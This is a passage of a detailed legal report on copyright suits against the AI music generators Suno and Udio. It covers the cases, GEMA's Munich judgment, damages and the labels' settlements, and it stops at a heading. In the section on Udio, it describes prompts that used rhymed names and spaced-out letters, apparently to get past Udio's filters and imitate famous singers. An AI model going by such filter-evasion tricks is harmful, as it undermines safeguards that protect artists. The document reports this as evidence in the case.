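The statute of limitations could matter more in the second suit than in the first. Copyright owners generally have three years to sue, and Suno told the Munich court that it had downloaded GEMA's six songs between early 2023 and mid-2024. Some of the copying in the second suit may therefore have happened more than three years before the labels filed it. But many American courts start the three years only when the owner discovered, or should have discovered, the infringement. The labels can argue that Suno concealed its training data, and that they filed the second suit less than three years after their first complaint.

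### The request for a pause and the new schedule

Suno asked Saylor on 30 October to pause the second suit until he decides the fair use motions in the first. It argued that the first case could settle whether the training was fair, whether market dilution counts as harm and whether the rolling cipher controls access. It promised to preserve the relevant data. No ruling on the request had been reported by early December.

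Suno has a good chance of getting the pause because Saylor's August order already mentioned the possibility. A pause would avoid arguing the same questions twice. The v6 allegations are the best reason to let at least part of the second suit continue, since a ruling on the earlier models may not show what Suno used for the new ones.

PayAuthors reports that Saylor also changed the schedule of the first case on the day Suno filed its request. The earlier dates come from ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor grants amended scheduling order in Suno case* (2025).

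| Step | Schedule set in December 2025 | Schedule set on 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of fact discovery | 6 March 2026 | 20 November 2026 for the anti-circumvention claim |
| First expert reports | 17 April 2026 | 28 January 2027 |
| Motions that could decide the case without a trial | 14 August 2026 | 22 June 2027 |

Older reports that expected a fair use ruling soon after August 2026 are therefore out of date. The latest change alone delayed the motions by about two and a half months to allow for evidence related to the second suit, even though Saylor had kept the additional recordings out of the first case to avoid delay.

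The June 2027 date is only the deadline for filing the motions. Each side then has to respond, and Saylor may hold a hearing. In the music publishers' case against Anthropic, the court had still not ruled almost nine months after the first such motion. At that pace, Saylor would not rule before March 2028.

### Other suits against Suno

Other plaintiffs do allege infringing outputs. Two days after his orders in the labels' case, Saylor dismissed a state-law claim by the country artist Tony Justice but let him proceed with claims that Suno's outputs infringe his music and that Suno bypassed YouTube's cipher. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026) notes that Saylor's ruling on the cipher followed his reasoning in the labels' case. Elvis Presley Enterprises and other rightsholders sued in California on 6 November 2026 over 859 works. *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s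 ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) reports that they submitted almost 50 recordings as examples of infringement and say the voice on them is identifiable as Presley's. The ELVIS Act protects a person's voice, so it may cover an imitation that Section 114(b) permits under copyright law. *Suno fait l’objet de deux nouvelles plaintes pour des imitations présumées d’Elvis* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Eminem's publisher alleges in a separate suit that Suno's outputs copy his lyrics. This claim is closer to GEMA's case than the labels' case is, because it concerns what songwriters wrote. None of these claims has yet led to a finding of infringement.

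ChatGPT Is Eating the World counts nine music cases against Suno in American federal courts: five in northern California, three in Massachusetts and one in Illinois. Loevy & Loevy's *Woulard v. Suno Complaint* (2025), filed for independent musicians, accuses Suno of replacing licensed music on a large scale. A company behind the instrumental duo The American Dollar says that Suno nearly eliminated its licensing revenue, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued by Poseidon Wave Media*. If that company can show which customers switched to Suno and why, that may be more concrete evidence of market harm than figures on AI uploads. Jason Isbell and three other artists have brought a proposed class action over their names and identities rather than their copyrights, accusing Suno of "encoding musicians' identities into its AI model", as quoted in Complete Music Update's *Latest Suno lawsuit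 accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights* (2026). Fair use under the Copyright Act would not be a direct defense to that claim.

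## Sony v. Udio in New York

Of the three major labels that sued Udio in New York in June 2024, only Sony is still suing. Its original suit now covers 333 recordings, and a second, filed in July 2026, covers 30,117. Both suits are pending and include an anti-circumvention claim. No court has ruled on Udio's fair use defence, and no date is set for a ruling.

### How Sony became the only label in the case

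Universal announced its settlement and plans for a licensed music service on 29 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025). Warner's companies left the case in November under Warner Music's *Stipulation of Dismissal* (2025). The remaining plaintiffs were Sony Music Entertainment and its subsidiaries Arista Music and Arista Records.

Sony is open to licensing, but Rob Stringer, who chairs its music group, has called "direct licensing in advance of launching new products" the only appropriate way to build them, Music Business Worldwide reports. Udio launched in April 2024 and took licences later. A win on fair use would strengthen Sony's position in negotiations with every AI company, but Sony also risks a ruling that training needs no licence.

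### Songs that sounded like other songs

The labels originally made separate claims for newer and pre-1972 recordings, both about the copies that Udio made for training. Before suing, the labels had asked Udio what it trained on, and Udio had refused to tell them. They therefore used the same test as with Suno, entering lyrics from well-known songs with descriptions that pointed to the originals. UMG Recordings' *Complaint* (2024) includes these examples:

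| Original | Label | Part of the prompt | Alleged resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My Girl", The Temptations | Universal | "my tempting 1964 girl smokey sing hitsville soul pop" | Melody, chords and backing vocals |
| "American Idiot", Green Day | Warner | "pop punk american alternative rock California 2004 rob Cavallo" | Melody |
| "All I Want for Christmas Is You", Mariah Carey | Sony | The singer's name with a space after each letter | Melody and chords |
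| "Billie Jean", Michael Jackson | Sony | "a 1983 song by an American singer and dancer" | Melody and rhythm |

Another prompt asked for a song by an artist whose name rhymes with "Truce Stringbean". The labels say even Bruce Springsteen's biggest fan would struggle to tell the resulting voice from his. The rhymes and odd spacing look like attempts to get past Udio's filters. When other users published similar imitations of Carey, Udio said their creator had exploited a bug that it had since fixed.

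As in the Suno case, the labels offered these outputs as evidence of training and did not allege that the outputs themselves infringed.

Udio disputed what the outputs proved in its *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to Complaint* (2024). The labels had also generated a song resembling Frank Sinatra's "My Way". Udio replied that Spotify has hundreds of recordings of that song, and that the melody belongs to the composition, which none of the labels owned. This objection is sound for the melodies, but it does not explain the voices. A model that can imitate Springsteen's singing has probably learned from his records, although the voice does not show which ones. The dispute over the outputs mattered less because Udio admitted in the same answer that its training data "presumably included" the labels' recordings.

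### Udio's fair use defence

Udio says its model stores information about musical styles, such as how drum beats differ between country and hip-hop, not copies of recordings. Like Suno, it describes the training copies as a hidden technical step. In its 2024 answer, Udio said no American court had ever rejected a fair use defense for such intermediate copying when the final product did not infringe. The cases it cited included ones about the Google Books search index and a plagiarism detector, and two about software that competed with the plaintiff's own products.

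The Third Circuit's ruling in *Ross* has made that claim out of date, though the ruling does not bind a New York judge. The Google Books decision is binding because it came from the federal appeals court for New York, but Google's index helped people find books, while Udio's service makes music for people to listen to. The software cases are closer in that they allowed competition, but much of a computer program is functional, so copyright protects it less strongly than a song.

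Sony can rely on a binding precedent of its own, *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which the same appeals court counted lost licence fees as market harm where a licensing market is "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The two California judges rejected this kind of argument for AI training as circular, but a New York judge would have to start from *Texaco*. Sony cites Udio's deals with Universal, Warner and others as proof that the market exists. Udio can answer that it signed some of those deals to end lawsuits, so they partly reflect the cost of litigation.

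Udio also relies on Section 114(b), which permits imitating a recording. Udio says Congress added this permission in 1971, when it first gave recordings federal protection, because some in the industry feared lawsuits over records that merely sounded alike.

### The anti-circumvention claim

The labels added this claim in UMG Recordings' *Amended Complaint*, while Universal and Warner were still plaintiffs. Udio asked Judge Alvin Hellerstein to dismiss it, arguing, as Suno does, that YouTube's rolling cipher controls copying, not access. Hellerstein refused on 15 April 2026.

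Trehan (2026), in *Notice of Supplemental Authority*, summarises the ruling for the labels. Judge Hellerstein drew on cases about DVD encryption, as Judge Saylor later did in Boston. Udio said the cipher works differently from DVD encryption, but Hellerstein could not assess the difference without evidence. He wrote that whether the cipher is an access control "requires a greater factual record than the pleadings contain" (quoted in Music Business Worldwide). Udio can raise the argument again later.

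The claim is pending, and Hellerstein has decided only that Sony's allegations are sufficient to proceed. Udio has admitted using the download tool YT-DLP to obtain some of its training data, according to Music Business Worldwide, but maintains that downloading publicly available videos is lawful. Much may depend on how YT-DLP handles the cipher, as in the Boston case.

### The dispute over the size of the training data

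On 22 May 2026, Sony asked to add recordings that it had found in Udio's training data. Its draft complaint gave the total number of audio files on which Udio had allegedly trained, and Udio wanted to keep that number secret. Sony had learned it under rules that required its representatives to inspect the data in a secure room, on computers without internet access, and with few exceptions barred them from taking copies away. Udio (2026) argued that competitors could compare their own datasets with the number and draw conclusions about Udio's training methods.

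Hellerstein granted Udio's request but withdrew his order on 3 June. His one-page decision let both sides argue the matter in the ordinary way, without making the number public. Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, had said that the size of a dataset reveals "strategic business choices", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music urges court to reject Udio’s bid to seal*. Sony Music Entertainment replied in its *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Udio’s Motion* (2026) that a single total reveals nothing about how Udio built its models, and that the public needs the total to understand the scale of the copying. No ruling on the renewed dispute had been reported by early December.

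Sony has the better argument on secrecy, since Udio did not explain what a competitor could do with one number. But the total matters less to fair use than Sony suggests. The third factor concerns how much of each work Udio copied, and Sony already alleges that Udio copied every recording in full. A very large total could even help Udio, because it would make any one recording less important to the model. The judge can also read the number while it is under seal.

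### The failed expansion and the second suit

Sony wanted to add 30,442 recordings to the 333 in the case. Hellerstein refused on 29 June. The parties had almost finished exchanging documents, and he wrote that the additions would "prejudice Defendants by delaying the resolution of the legal questions", according to a notice on the website of Udio's lawyers, Latham & Watkins. He said Sony could still seek damages for the other recordings but did not have to do so in this lawsuit. Judge Saylor took the same approach in the Suno case in Boston seven weeks later.

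Sony and nine affiliated labels filed a new suit on 20 July. According to Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again, claiming infringement of 30,000 tracks*, it covers 30,117 recordings by artists including Beyoncé, Britney Spears and Harry Styles. That is 325 fewer than Sony had tried to add. The labels make separate claims for newer recordings, older recordings and circumvention.

Sony Music Entertainment's *Complaint* (2026) describes how the labels used Audible Magic, as in the Suno case, to compare the training data with known recordings. The comparison matched hundreds of thousands of files to recordings that Sony or its affiliates own or control. These matches are much better evidence of copying than the outputs in the 2024 complaint. A fingerprint identifies a particular recording, so the existence of many versions of "My Way" would not explain a match. Udio would also find it awkward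 to call the method unreliable, because it uses Audible Magic to check its own outputs.

Sony also alleges that Udio keeps the recordings in a permanent library for training future models, similar to the pirated library that Judge Alsup condemned in *Bartz*. However, Udio told the court in 2024 that it had preserved its training data for the lawsuit, as a company facing such a suit must, so its still having the files is weak evidence of a permanent library. Sony would need to show that Udio kept or used them for business purposes.

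Another new allegation is that Udio's models have "indelibly memorized" Sony's recordings. The Munich court made a similar finding about six compositions in Suno's models, but none of Sony's three claims depends on memorisation.

### The prompt and output logs

On 1 December 2026, Judge Jeannette Vargas ordered Udio to produce a sample of its prompt and output logs, which record what users typed and the music they received, by 18 December. According to Bot Mutiny, both sides had asked to move the deadline from 20 November and had hired a neutral statistician to help them agree on a representative sample. The order does not give the sample's size or the period it covers.

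The sample could show how often ordinary users receive a close copy of a song, which the outputs GEMA selected for the Munich case did not show.

| Question | GEMA's own prompts | A representative sample of Udio's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model reproduce a particular song? | One close output may be enough to show it | Only if a user in the sample happened to get that song |
| How often do users receive close copies? | Cannot show this | Can estimate it, within a margin of error |
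| What do users ask for? | Cannot show this | Can show it directly |
| Do the outputs reduce sales or licence fees? | Can show only that a substitute is possible | Needs further evidence about listening, sales and licensing |

A random sample of Udio tracks with no close copies would give the judge an upper limit on how often Udio produces them, which the Munich court did not have, but it would not prove that Udio never does. If none of 10,000 tracks resembled a Sony recording, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03 per cent at a 95 per cent confidence level (3 divided by 10,000, by a common statistical rule). The labels said in 2024 that Udio was reportedly producing 864,000 files a day. At that volume, 0.03 per cent would be about 260 close copies a day.

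American claimants can also withhold some of their failed attempts. In June 2026, a federal court in California held that Disney did not have to give the image generator Midjourney the prompts that had produced no material for its complaint (Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*). If New York judges took the same view, Udio could not calculate a success rate from the labels' own tests. Udio's own logs avoid this problem because users did not write their prompts for a lawsuit, provided that the sample excludes any prompts by the labels' lawyers.

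The logs may matter even if they contain few close copies. Sony quotes Sanchez's remark, in Music Business Worldwide's *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on ‘walled gardens’ in AI music*, that more than 90 per cent of users ask for a song in the style of a favourite artist or song. The sample could show whether he is right. If he is, Sony could argue that people use Udio to get substitutes for famous artists' records. Section 114(b) permits such imitations, but Sony could still cite them under the first and fourth fair use factors. If many users instead make songs for birthdays or, like one man in Udio's answer, for a marriage proposal, the threat to record sales would look smaller.

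Market dilution does not depend on close copies, but to prove it Sony would need to know what happened to the songs after users generated them. A user may generate twenty versions and publish only one, so a sample that treats all twenty equally is weak evidence of competition on Spotify. Sony would have to combine the logs with data on plays and revenue.

A fair sample would also include logs from the first months after the launch in April 2024. Udio changed its filters after users found ways to imitate famous singers, and it is now building a service that does not let users take their songs elsewhere. Logs from late 2026 could therefore make the earlier product look less harmful than it was.

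### No date for a fair use ruling

The deadline for producing documents moved from 26 June to 25 August 2026, and the logs had still not been produced in December. Both sides are expected to ask for summary judgment on fair use, but no deadline for those motions has been reported. Bot Mutiny reports that the court has adjourned all conferences without setting new dates. The Boston case has a June 2027 deadline for its motions, so a ruling on Suno may well come first.

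## What the courts can order Suno and Udio to do or pay

The Munich court is the only one so far to grant remedies for infringement against either company. Its orders concern six songs and may bring GEMA little money, but they ban Suno from offering any model in Germany that contains those songs. The American labels are asking for much larger sums. The legal maximum in the second Suno suit is about $9 billion, more than Suno is worth.

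### The Munich orders

Unless GEMA consents, LG München I forbids Suno from:

1. copying the six works in the United States to train a music generator;
2. copying them in Germany by storing them in a model's parameters, as in versions 3.5 and 4;
3. communicating them to the public in Germany by offering such a model or an application that uses one;
4. copying and publishing altered versions of them, as in the outputs that GEMA submitted.

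For each breach, the court can fine Suno up to 250,000 euros or order detention for up to six months. The fines go to the state, not to GEMA.

The second and third orders affect Suno's product most. As GEMA argued in court, filtering prompts or outputs does not remove a song from the model's parameters. Suno could satisfy the second order by moving its German servers abroad, but the third would still stop it from offering the model to German users. To keep serving them, Suno would have to replace the model or get a licence from GEMA.

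Suno must also tell GEMA how often it infringed and how much revenue it earned by infringing, and it owes GEMA damages. These two orders cover only "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". They exclude Alphaville's "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan", presumably because GEMA had no supplementary agreement with one of the writers. Both orders apply to Suno's conduct in Germany from 1 July 2023, and Suno released its test version that month. The court set no start date for the copying in America.

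The court has not fixed an amount, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes that the damages may be hard to quantify. For the training in the United States, GEMA could claim either its actual loss and Suno's profits, or statutory damages, which are set per work and require no proof of loss. It has not claimed statutory damages so far. Even at the maximum of $150,000 a work, statutory damages for four works would come to only $600,000.

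GEMA needs Suno's figures to calculate its loss. American copyright law gives owners no separate right to such information because they can get it through pretrial discovery. German procedure has no discovery, but German copyright law gives owners a right to the information. If the court had combined American copyright law with German procedure, GEMA could not have obtained the figures, although it could have under either country's system alone. The court filled the gap with the general good-faith rule in Section 242 of the German Civil Code.

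Once the judgment is final, GEMA has six weeks to publish the orders in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a national newspaper, at Suno's expense. The notice would fill a quarter of page 3 in the weekend business section. According to PPC Land, the court allowed this because the ruling matters to every author whose works developers have used for training. Suno must also pay the costs of the case and 5,049.70 euros for the legal fees GEMA incurred before the suit, a figure based on a dispute value of 600,000 euros.

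### The eBay test for the American training ban

The Munich court applied American rules on injunctions to the training in America. Under 17 U.S.C. 502, a court "may" ban further infringement but does not have to. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the Supreme Court set four conditions for an injunction, which American courts also apply to copyright. The claimant must have suffered irreparable harm, money must be an inadequate remedy, the balance of hardships must justify a ban, and the ban must not harm the public interest.

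On irreparable harm, the court said that Suno was still using the models and could not undo the copying. It added that GEMA could not calculate its loss because GEMA did not know how many similar outputs other users had received. The court noted that this second argument sometimes fails in America when the claimant seeks statutory damages. GEMA chose not to claim them, which helped it get the injunction.

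The court considered money inadequate because it would compensate GEMA only for the past. It also rejected the price of a licence as a measure of the harm, because a licence also sets how long, where and how the licensee may use a work. On hardship, it said that Suno could avoid the ban by taking a licence, and that Suno had bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher although GEMA was willing to grant a licence. The public would still have other music generators.

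Suno replied that there was nothing left to stop because it had finished training these models. But the American rule on voluntary cessation requires a defendant who stops by choice to show clearly that the conduct is not reasonably likely to recur, and Suno had not tried to show this.

The finding that money would be an inadequate remedy is the most doubtful. GEMA says on its website that it wants licence fees and does not seek to keep its works out of AI systems in general, and a claimant who would accept payment will find it harder to show that payment is inadequate. The Supreme Court held in *eBay* that willingness to license does not automatically rule out an injunction, so the Munich court was entitled to grant one, but an American judge could reasonably have refused. Much of the harm the Munich court described also came from the models and outputs, which the other three orders already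 cover. The American order adds only a ban on new training copies.

### Appeal, enforcement and the retired models

Suno said it might appeal, but no appeal had been reported by early December. German law normally allows one month from receipt of the full judgment, and the text was circulating by 3 August, so the deadline has probably passed. Suno may well have appealed without any press coverage, since GEMA would have had good reason to announce a final victory if it had not.

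King (2026) described the judgment as "not yet enforceable" on the day it came out. In fact, GEMA can enforce it before it is final by posting security:

- 150,000 euros for each of the four bans;
- 70,000 euros for disclosure and damages;
- 10,000 euros for the newspaper notice;
- 110 per cent of the amount it wants to collect for legal costs.

GEMA would therefore have to post 600,000 euros to enforce all four bans, or 150,000 euros to enforce only the ban on offering the models in Germany. If a higher court then overturned the judgment, GEMA would have to compensate Suno for any loss the enforcement had caused. Months without German customers could cost Suno a lot, which gives GEMA a reason to wait. There have been no reports that GEMA has enforced any of the orders.

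Suno has since withdrawn the models at issue in the case, apparently because of its settlement with Warner rather than the case itself. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to* (2026) reports that Suno agreed in that settlement to shut down its original model. Suno replaced its older models worldwide in September, and no change specific to Germany has been reported. The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* also links Suno's new download limits to the Warner settlement.

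If v6 does not contain the six songs, as Suno's account of its training data suggests, Suno has in effect complied with the bans on storing them and on offering a model that contains them. If v6 did contain them, the bans would apply to it too, because German injunctions also cover conduct that is essentially the same as what they prohibit. Retiring the old models does not remove the songs users have already made with them, and Suno still owes GEMA information and damages for past infringement.

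### Obstacles to the German order in America

GEMA would have difficulty getting an American court to enforce the ban on training. Germany and the United States have no treaty on recognising each other's judgments, so enforcement depends mainly on state law. Most states have a statute for foreign judgments that award money, but these statutes do not cover injunctions or fines. A judge could enforce an injunction out of respect for the German court but would not have to.

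Suno could also argue that the Munich court had no jurisdiction over training in America, because the court relied on a special rule for collecting societies. GEMA would be asking an American judge to enforce a German court's view of fair use when Judge Saylor in Boston has not yet ruled on the same defence.

A final award of damages for a fixed amount would be easier to enforce than the injunction. GEMA might not need an American court to collect it, because it could try to collect from assets that Suno has in Germany or elsewhere in the European Union, such as payments due from customers. German fines might be collected the same way. But before a German court could fine Suno for new training in America, GEMA would have to prove that the training happened. Without discovery, its best evidence would probably be new outputs that resemble the six songs.

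### Statutory damages

The American labels can also choose statutory damages. Under 17 U.S.C. 504(c), the normal range is $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, however many copies the defendant made. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, which generally means the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. A court can reduce the minimum to $200 if the defendant had no reason to know it was infringing.

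According to Music Business Worldwide, Universal and Sony are seeking up to $150,000 per work in the first Suno suit. The table shows the number of recordings in each label suit multiplied by the sums in the statute.

| Suit | Recordings | At 750 dollars | At 30,000 dollars | At 150,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First suit against Suno | 560 | 420,000 | 16.8 million | 84 million |
| Second suit against Suno | 60,202 | 45.2 million | 1.81 billion | 9.03 billion |
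| First suit against Udio | 333 | 249,750 | 10.0 million | 50.0 million |
| Second suit against Udio | 30,117 | 22.6 million | 904 million | 4.52 billion |

The highest figure in each row is 200 times the lowest, so the award depends heavily on whether the infringement was wilful. To show that it was, the labels can point to Suno's use of software that got around YouTube's rolling cipher. Suno can answer that it reasonably believed its training was fair use, citing *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. That answer is weaker for the downloading, given what the court held in *Bartz* about the pirated library.

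Investors valued Suno at 5.4 billion dollars in June 2026. The company said in February that it was on course for 300 million dollars in annual revenue, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*. Suno could probably pay the minimum award in the second suit, which would be about 15 per cent of that revenue. At 30,000 dollars a recording, the award would equal six years of that revenue.

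Past cases suggest amounts between these extremes. In *Sony BMG v. Tenenbaum* (2013), the federal appeals court for Massachusetts upheld an award of 675,000 dollars against a student who had wilfully shared 30 songs online. At that rate of 22,500 dollars a song, the award in the second Suno suit would be about 1.35 billion dollars. Anthropic's settlement, which a court approved on 20 July 2026 according to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), was for 3,000 dollars a book. At the same rate per song, the second Suno suit would cost about 181 million dollars and the second Udio suit about 90 million.

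Neither case is a close match. A jury that awards 22,500 dollars for each of 30 songs may not do the same for 60,000, and Anthropic settled only after losing its fair use defense for its pirated library. But the settlement shows that a company sued over many works may pay far less than the maximum and still pay a great deal.

Udio might also argue that fewer works count, because the statute treats all parts of a compilation as one work. An album of twelve tracks would then bring one award instead of twelve. The federal appeals court for New York accepted this argument for albums in *Bryant v. Media Right* (2010), but in *EMI v. MP3tunes* (2016) it allowed separate awards for songs that the labels had also released individually. Labels now sell and stream most tracks individually, so the argument may not reduce the total much.

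Copyright registration could limit the damages available to the labels. An owner generally cannot get statutory damages for a recording if the infringement began before the owner registered the copyright, though recordings from before 1972 have a separate filing rule. If Suno successfully challenged the registrations for some recordings in the second suit, the labels could still seek their actual losses and Suno's profits from those recordings, but they would have to prove what each recording contributed.

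### Damages for circumvention

The anti-circumvention claims carry separate damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. No court has decided what counts as one act in these cases. If there was one act per recording, the maximum would be about $150.5 million in the second Suno suit and $75.3 million in the second Udio suit. The first suits would add $1.4 million for Suno and about $830,000 for Udio. The totals could be lower if the companies did not take every recording from YouTube, or higher if they downloaded some recordings more than once.

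These sums are small compared with the maximum for wilful infringement. But if the labels won the dispute over YouTube's cipher, they might recover these sums even if the companies owed nothing for the training because it was fair use. For Suno, 150.5 million dollars is about half a year's revenue at the rate it reported in February.

### Injunctions in the American cases

American courts can also order Suno and Udio to stop infringing, and can order the destruction of infringing copies under 17 U.S.C. 503. Those copies could include the recordings in the companies' training data. It is less certain that a court could order the destruction of the models. It would first have to find either that a model contains copies of the recordings or that the law allows it to order the destruction of a model made with them.

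To get an injunction, the labels would have to pass the *eBay* test. Their position is weaker than GEMA's in one respect, because they can ask for a fixed sum per recording. That makes it harder for them to argue that their losses are too difficult to calculate for money to be an adequate remedy. Their licensing deals with AI companies also suggest that they would accept payment. They could reply that they need to control who uses their recordings and on what terms, and that damages for past copying do not restore that control.

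Since Suno has retired its older models, an injunction would affect its current product only if the labels proved that v6 also depends on unlicensed recordings, or if the judge ordered remedies that covered v6 in some other way. But an American injunction could cover tens of thousands of recordings, and it would bind Suno in the United States, where it trains its models, without needing recognition by a foreign court. If Suno disobeyed, the judge could hold it in contempt.

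## The settlements of Universal and Warner with Udio and Suno

Universal settled with Udio on 29 October 2025, Warner with Udio on 19 November and Warner with Suno on 25 November. In all three settlements, the label dropped its claims and agreed to license music to the company it had sued. The companies have not disclosed the prices. Most public information about the terms comes from press releases, which describe future products in more detail than legal obligations.

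| | Universal and Udio | Warner and Udio | Warner and Suno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights mentioned | Recordings and compositions | Recordings, compositions and voices | Music for training, compositions, voices, names and likenesses |
| Artists' consent | No rule in the announcement | Opt-in for voices and compositions | Opt-in for voices, names, likenesses and compositions |
| Payment for past copying | Yes, amount secret | None announced | None announced |
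| Can songs leave the service? | No | No | Yes, within limits |

### Universal and Udio

The first settlement took Universal's labels out of the New York case. It ended their claims over newer and pre-1972 recordings, and their claim that Udio had bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher.

Universal Music Group (2025) announced a "compensatory legal settlement" with Udio and licences for recorded music and publishing. The word "compensatory" implies that Udio agreed to pay something for its past conduct. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal, and Universal did not say how long the licences last.

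The New York lawsuit concerned only recordings, but the deal also gives Udio rights to compositions. Udio needs these because its planned service will let subscribers customise existing music, and anyone who remixes a Universal recording also uses the composition. Co-writers often have different publishers, so Universal's publishing arm may control only part of that composition. The announcement does not specify how Udio will get permission for the other shares.

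Universal's announcement contains no rule on artists' consent. Udio said in its FAQs that artists would have to opt in before the new service could use their music, according to Mixmag's *Warner Music strikes licensing deal with AI start-up Udio following infringement settlement*.

### Warner and Udio

Warner's deal with Udio was the second settlement in the New York suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025). The two companies ended the claims by an agreed filing, so the judge did not rule on them.

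Warner Music Group (2025) said that its agreement with Udio resolved the litigation and covered both its recordings and its publishing business. The statement did not mention compensation for past copying, but Udio may still have paid some.

Warner was more specific than Universal about consent. Users will be able to make remixes, covers and new songs with the voices of artists and the compositions of songwriters "who choose to participate", and Udio will credit and pay those artists and songwriters. Singers and songwriters apparently choose separately. If a singer agreed but the writer of her best-known song did not, users could presumably put her voice on a new song but could not cover the old one.

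This promise covers what users can make. It does not clearly let artists keep their recordings out of the training data, which is the use the labels sued over.

### Warner and Suno

Six days later, Warner settled its copyright claims in the Boston case against Suno. Its companies never had an anti-circumvention claim in that case, because Judge Saylor did not allow the labels to add one until August 2026, after Warner had left.

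Warner Music Group (2025) promised artists and songwriters full control over the use of their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions in new AI-made songs. The list does not include recordings, probably because a label usually owns its artists' recordings but has weaker rights over their voices and faces. If so, Warner may be able to license an old album for training without asking the singer, unless the singer's contract requires it to ask, though the announcement does not settle this.

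Suno also bought Songkick, a service that helps people find concerts, from Warner. Neither company announced a price. Even if the total that Suno paid Warner became public, it would be hard to tell how much was for music, how much for Songkick and how much for ending the lawsuit.

The deal protects Suno only against Warner. Koda, a Danish collecting society, sued Suno in Copenhagen in the same month, and its Canadian counterpart SOCAN followed in September 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). Round Hill, a publisher seeking damages it says could exceed $1 billion, has said it does not intend to settle.

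### Udio becomes a closed service

Under the Universal deal, Udio had to turn its existing product into a "walled garden". Users can still generate, play and share songs inside Udio, but they cannot take them elsewhere. Udio also agreed to add filters and audio fingerprinting.

Udio immediately switched off downloads. Subscribers could no longer put their songs on streaming services or use them in their own videos, and many were furious, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025) reports. The Associated Press described an apparent exodus of paying users.

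A few days later Udio partly relented and gave users 48 hours, starting at 11 a.m. Eastern time on 3 November, to download their past creations. The AI Musicpreneur, a newsletter for musicians, reports that subscribers had threatened legal action, and that they kept full ownership and commercial rights in the songs they saved. Songs from Udio's unlicensed models can therefore still earn money on other services despite the settlement.

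A closed service deals with much of the labels' market dilution problem. A song that cannot leave Udio takes no share of the revenue that a streaming service divides among its tracks. It can still take up time that a listener would have spent on other music, but the labels now receive licence income from Udio.

Udio had promised to launch the licensed service in 2026, but no launch had been reported by early December. In a September staff note quoted in Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026), Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, still listed Udio among the partners with upcoming products. The older service was still running in August, with downloads disabled, according to rgb.ir's *Udio, and the downloads that were switched off*.

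In July, Udio adopted the standard copy-protection systems of Google, Apple and Microsoft, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). This is a little awkward for a company defending its own downloads from YouTube, but it is not a legal contradiction. Those systems encrypt the stream, as DVDs do, and Udio argues in New York that YouTube's rolling cipher works differently.

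### Suno limits downloads

Warner accepted a looser arrangement with Suno. According to its announcement, users would not be able to download songs made on Suno's free plan, and paying users would have a monthly download limit, with the option to buy more downloads.

Suno introduced the limits on 3 September 2026, and they are slightly more generous than the announcement. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) sets them out:

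- **Free:** seven trial downloads in total, for personal use only.
- **Pro:** 20 downloads a month, with commercial rights.
- **Premier:** 60 downloads a month, with commercial rights, and no limit in Suno Studio, a tool for editing and producing tracks.

The limits also apply to songs that users made before September. Unused downloads do not carry over to the next month. Some customers had bought a year's subscription with unlimited downloads, and Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* tells them only that they can cancel.

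According to the Munich court, Suno's two paid plans allowed 500 and 2,000 new songs a month. If those limits still apply, subscribers can download about 4 per cent of their allowance on the cheaper plan and 3 per cent on the more expensive one. This significantly restricts anyone who generates songs in bulk. Suno said it wanted to stop "bad actors" from exporting music on a large scale. Music Business Worldwide takes this to mean people who upload masses of tracks to streaming services and collect royalties from fake plays. A coalition for artists' rights had called Suno a "fraud-fodder factory".

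Suno's users can still download a large number of songs. Suno has more than two million paying subscribers, according to Axios, and if each used the smaller allowance in full, they would download 40 million songs a month. Most people surely download less, but Suno also sells extra downloads and exempts Studio from the limits. The limits make exporting songs in bulk more expensive but still possible, so they reduce dilution much less than Udio's ban does.

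### The v6 models and the products still to come

Suno launched its licensed models on 9 September 2026. The main model is v6. It and the less predictable v6-wild are for subscribers, while the faster v6-mini is free. Axios reports that Suno trained them on licensed Warner music and its own user data. Suno also has deals with the music company BMG and the distributor Believe, but was only starting to add their music to the models at launch. As recently as April, Believe had blocked the distribution of songs made with Suno.

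Universal and Sony dispute that v6 is free of their recordings. If Suno's account is right, the launch is important evidence that a company can build a commercial music generator with the recordings of only one major label. Suno had trained its earlier models on tens of millions of recordings, and it calls v6 its best so far.

Songs made with the retired models stay in users' libraries, where users can play, share and, within the limits, download them. Users can also remix or cover those songs with the new models.

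The part of the Warner deal that involves artists directly has barely begun. In *Introducing v6*, Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman (2026), describes "opt-in experiences built around individual artists" as the next step, an idea he had announced when the Warner deal was signed ten months earlier. One singer, Ali Gatie, already lets fans change the lyrics and style of his songs on Suno as an experiment. Otherwise, Suno still blocks prompts that ask for a song in the likeness of a known artist.

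### Why the labels chose differently

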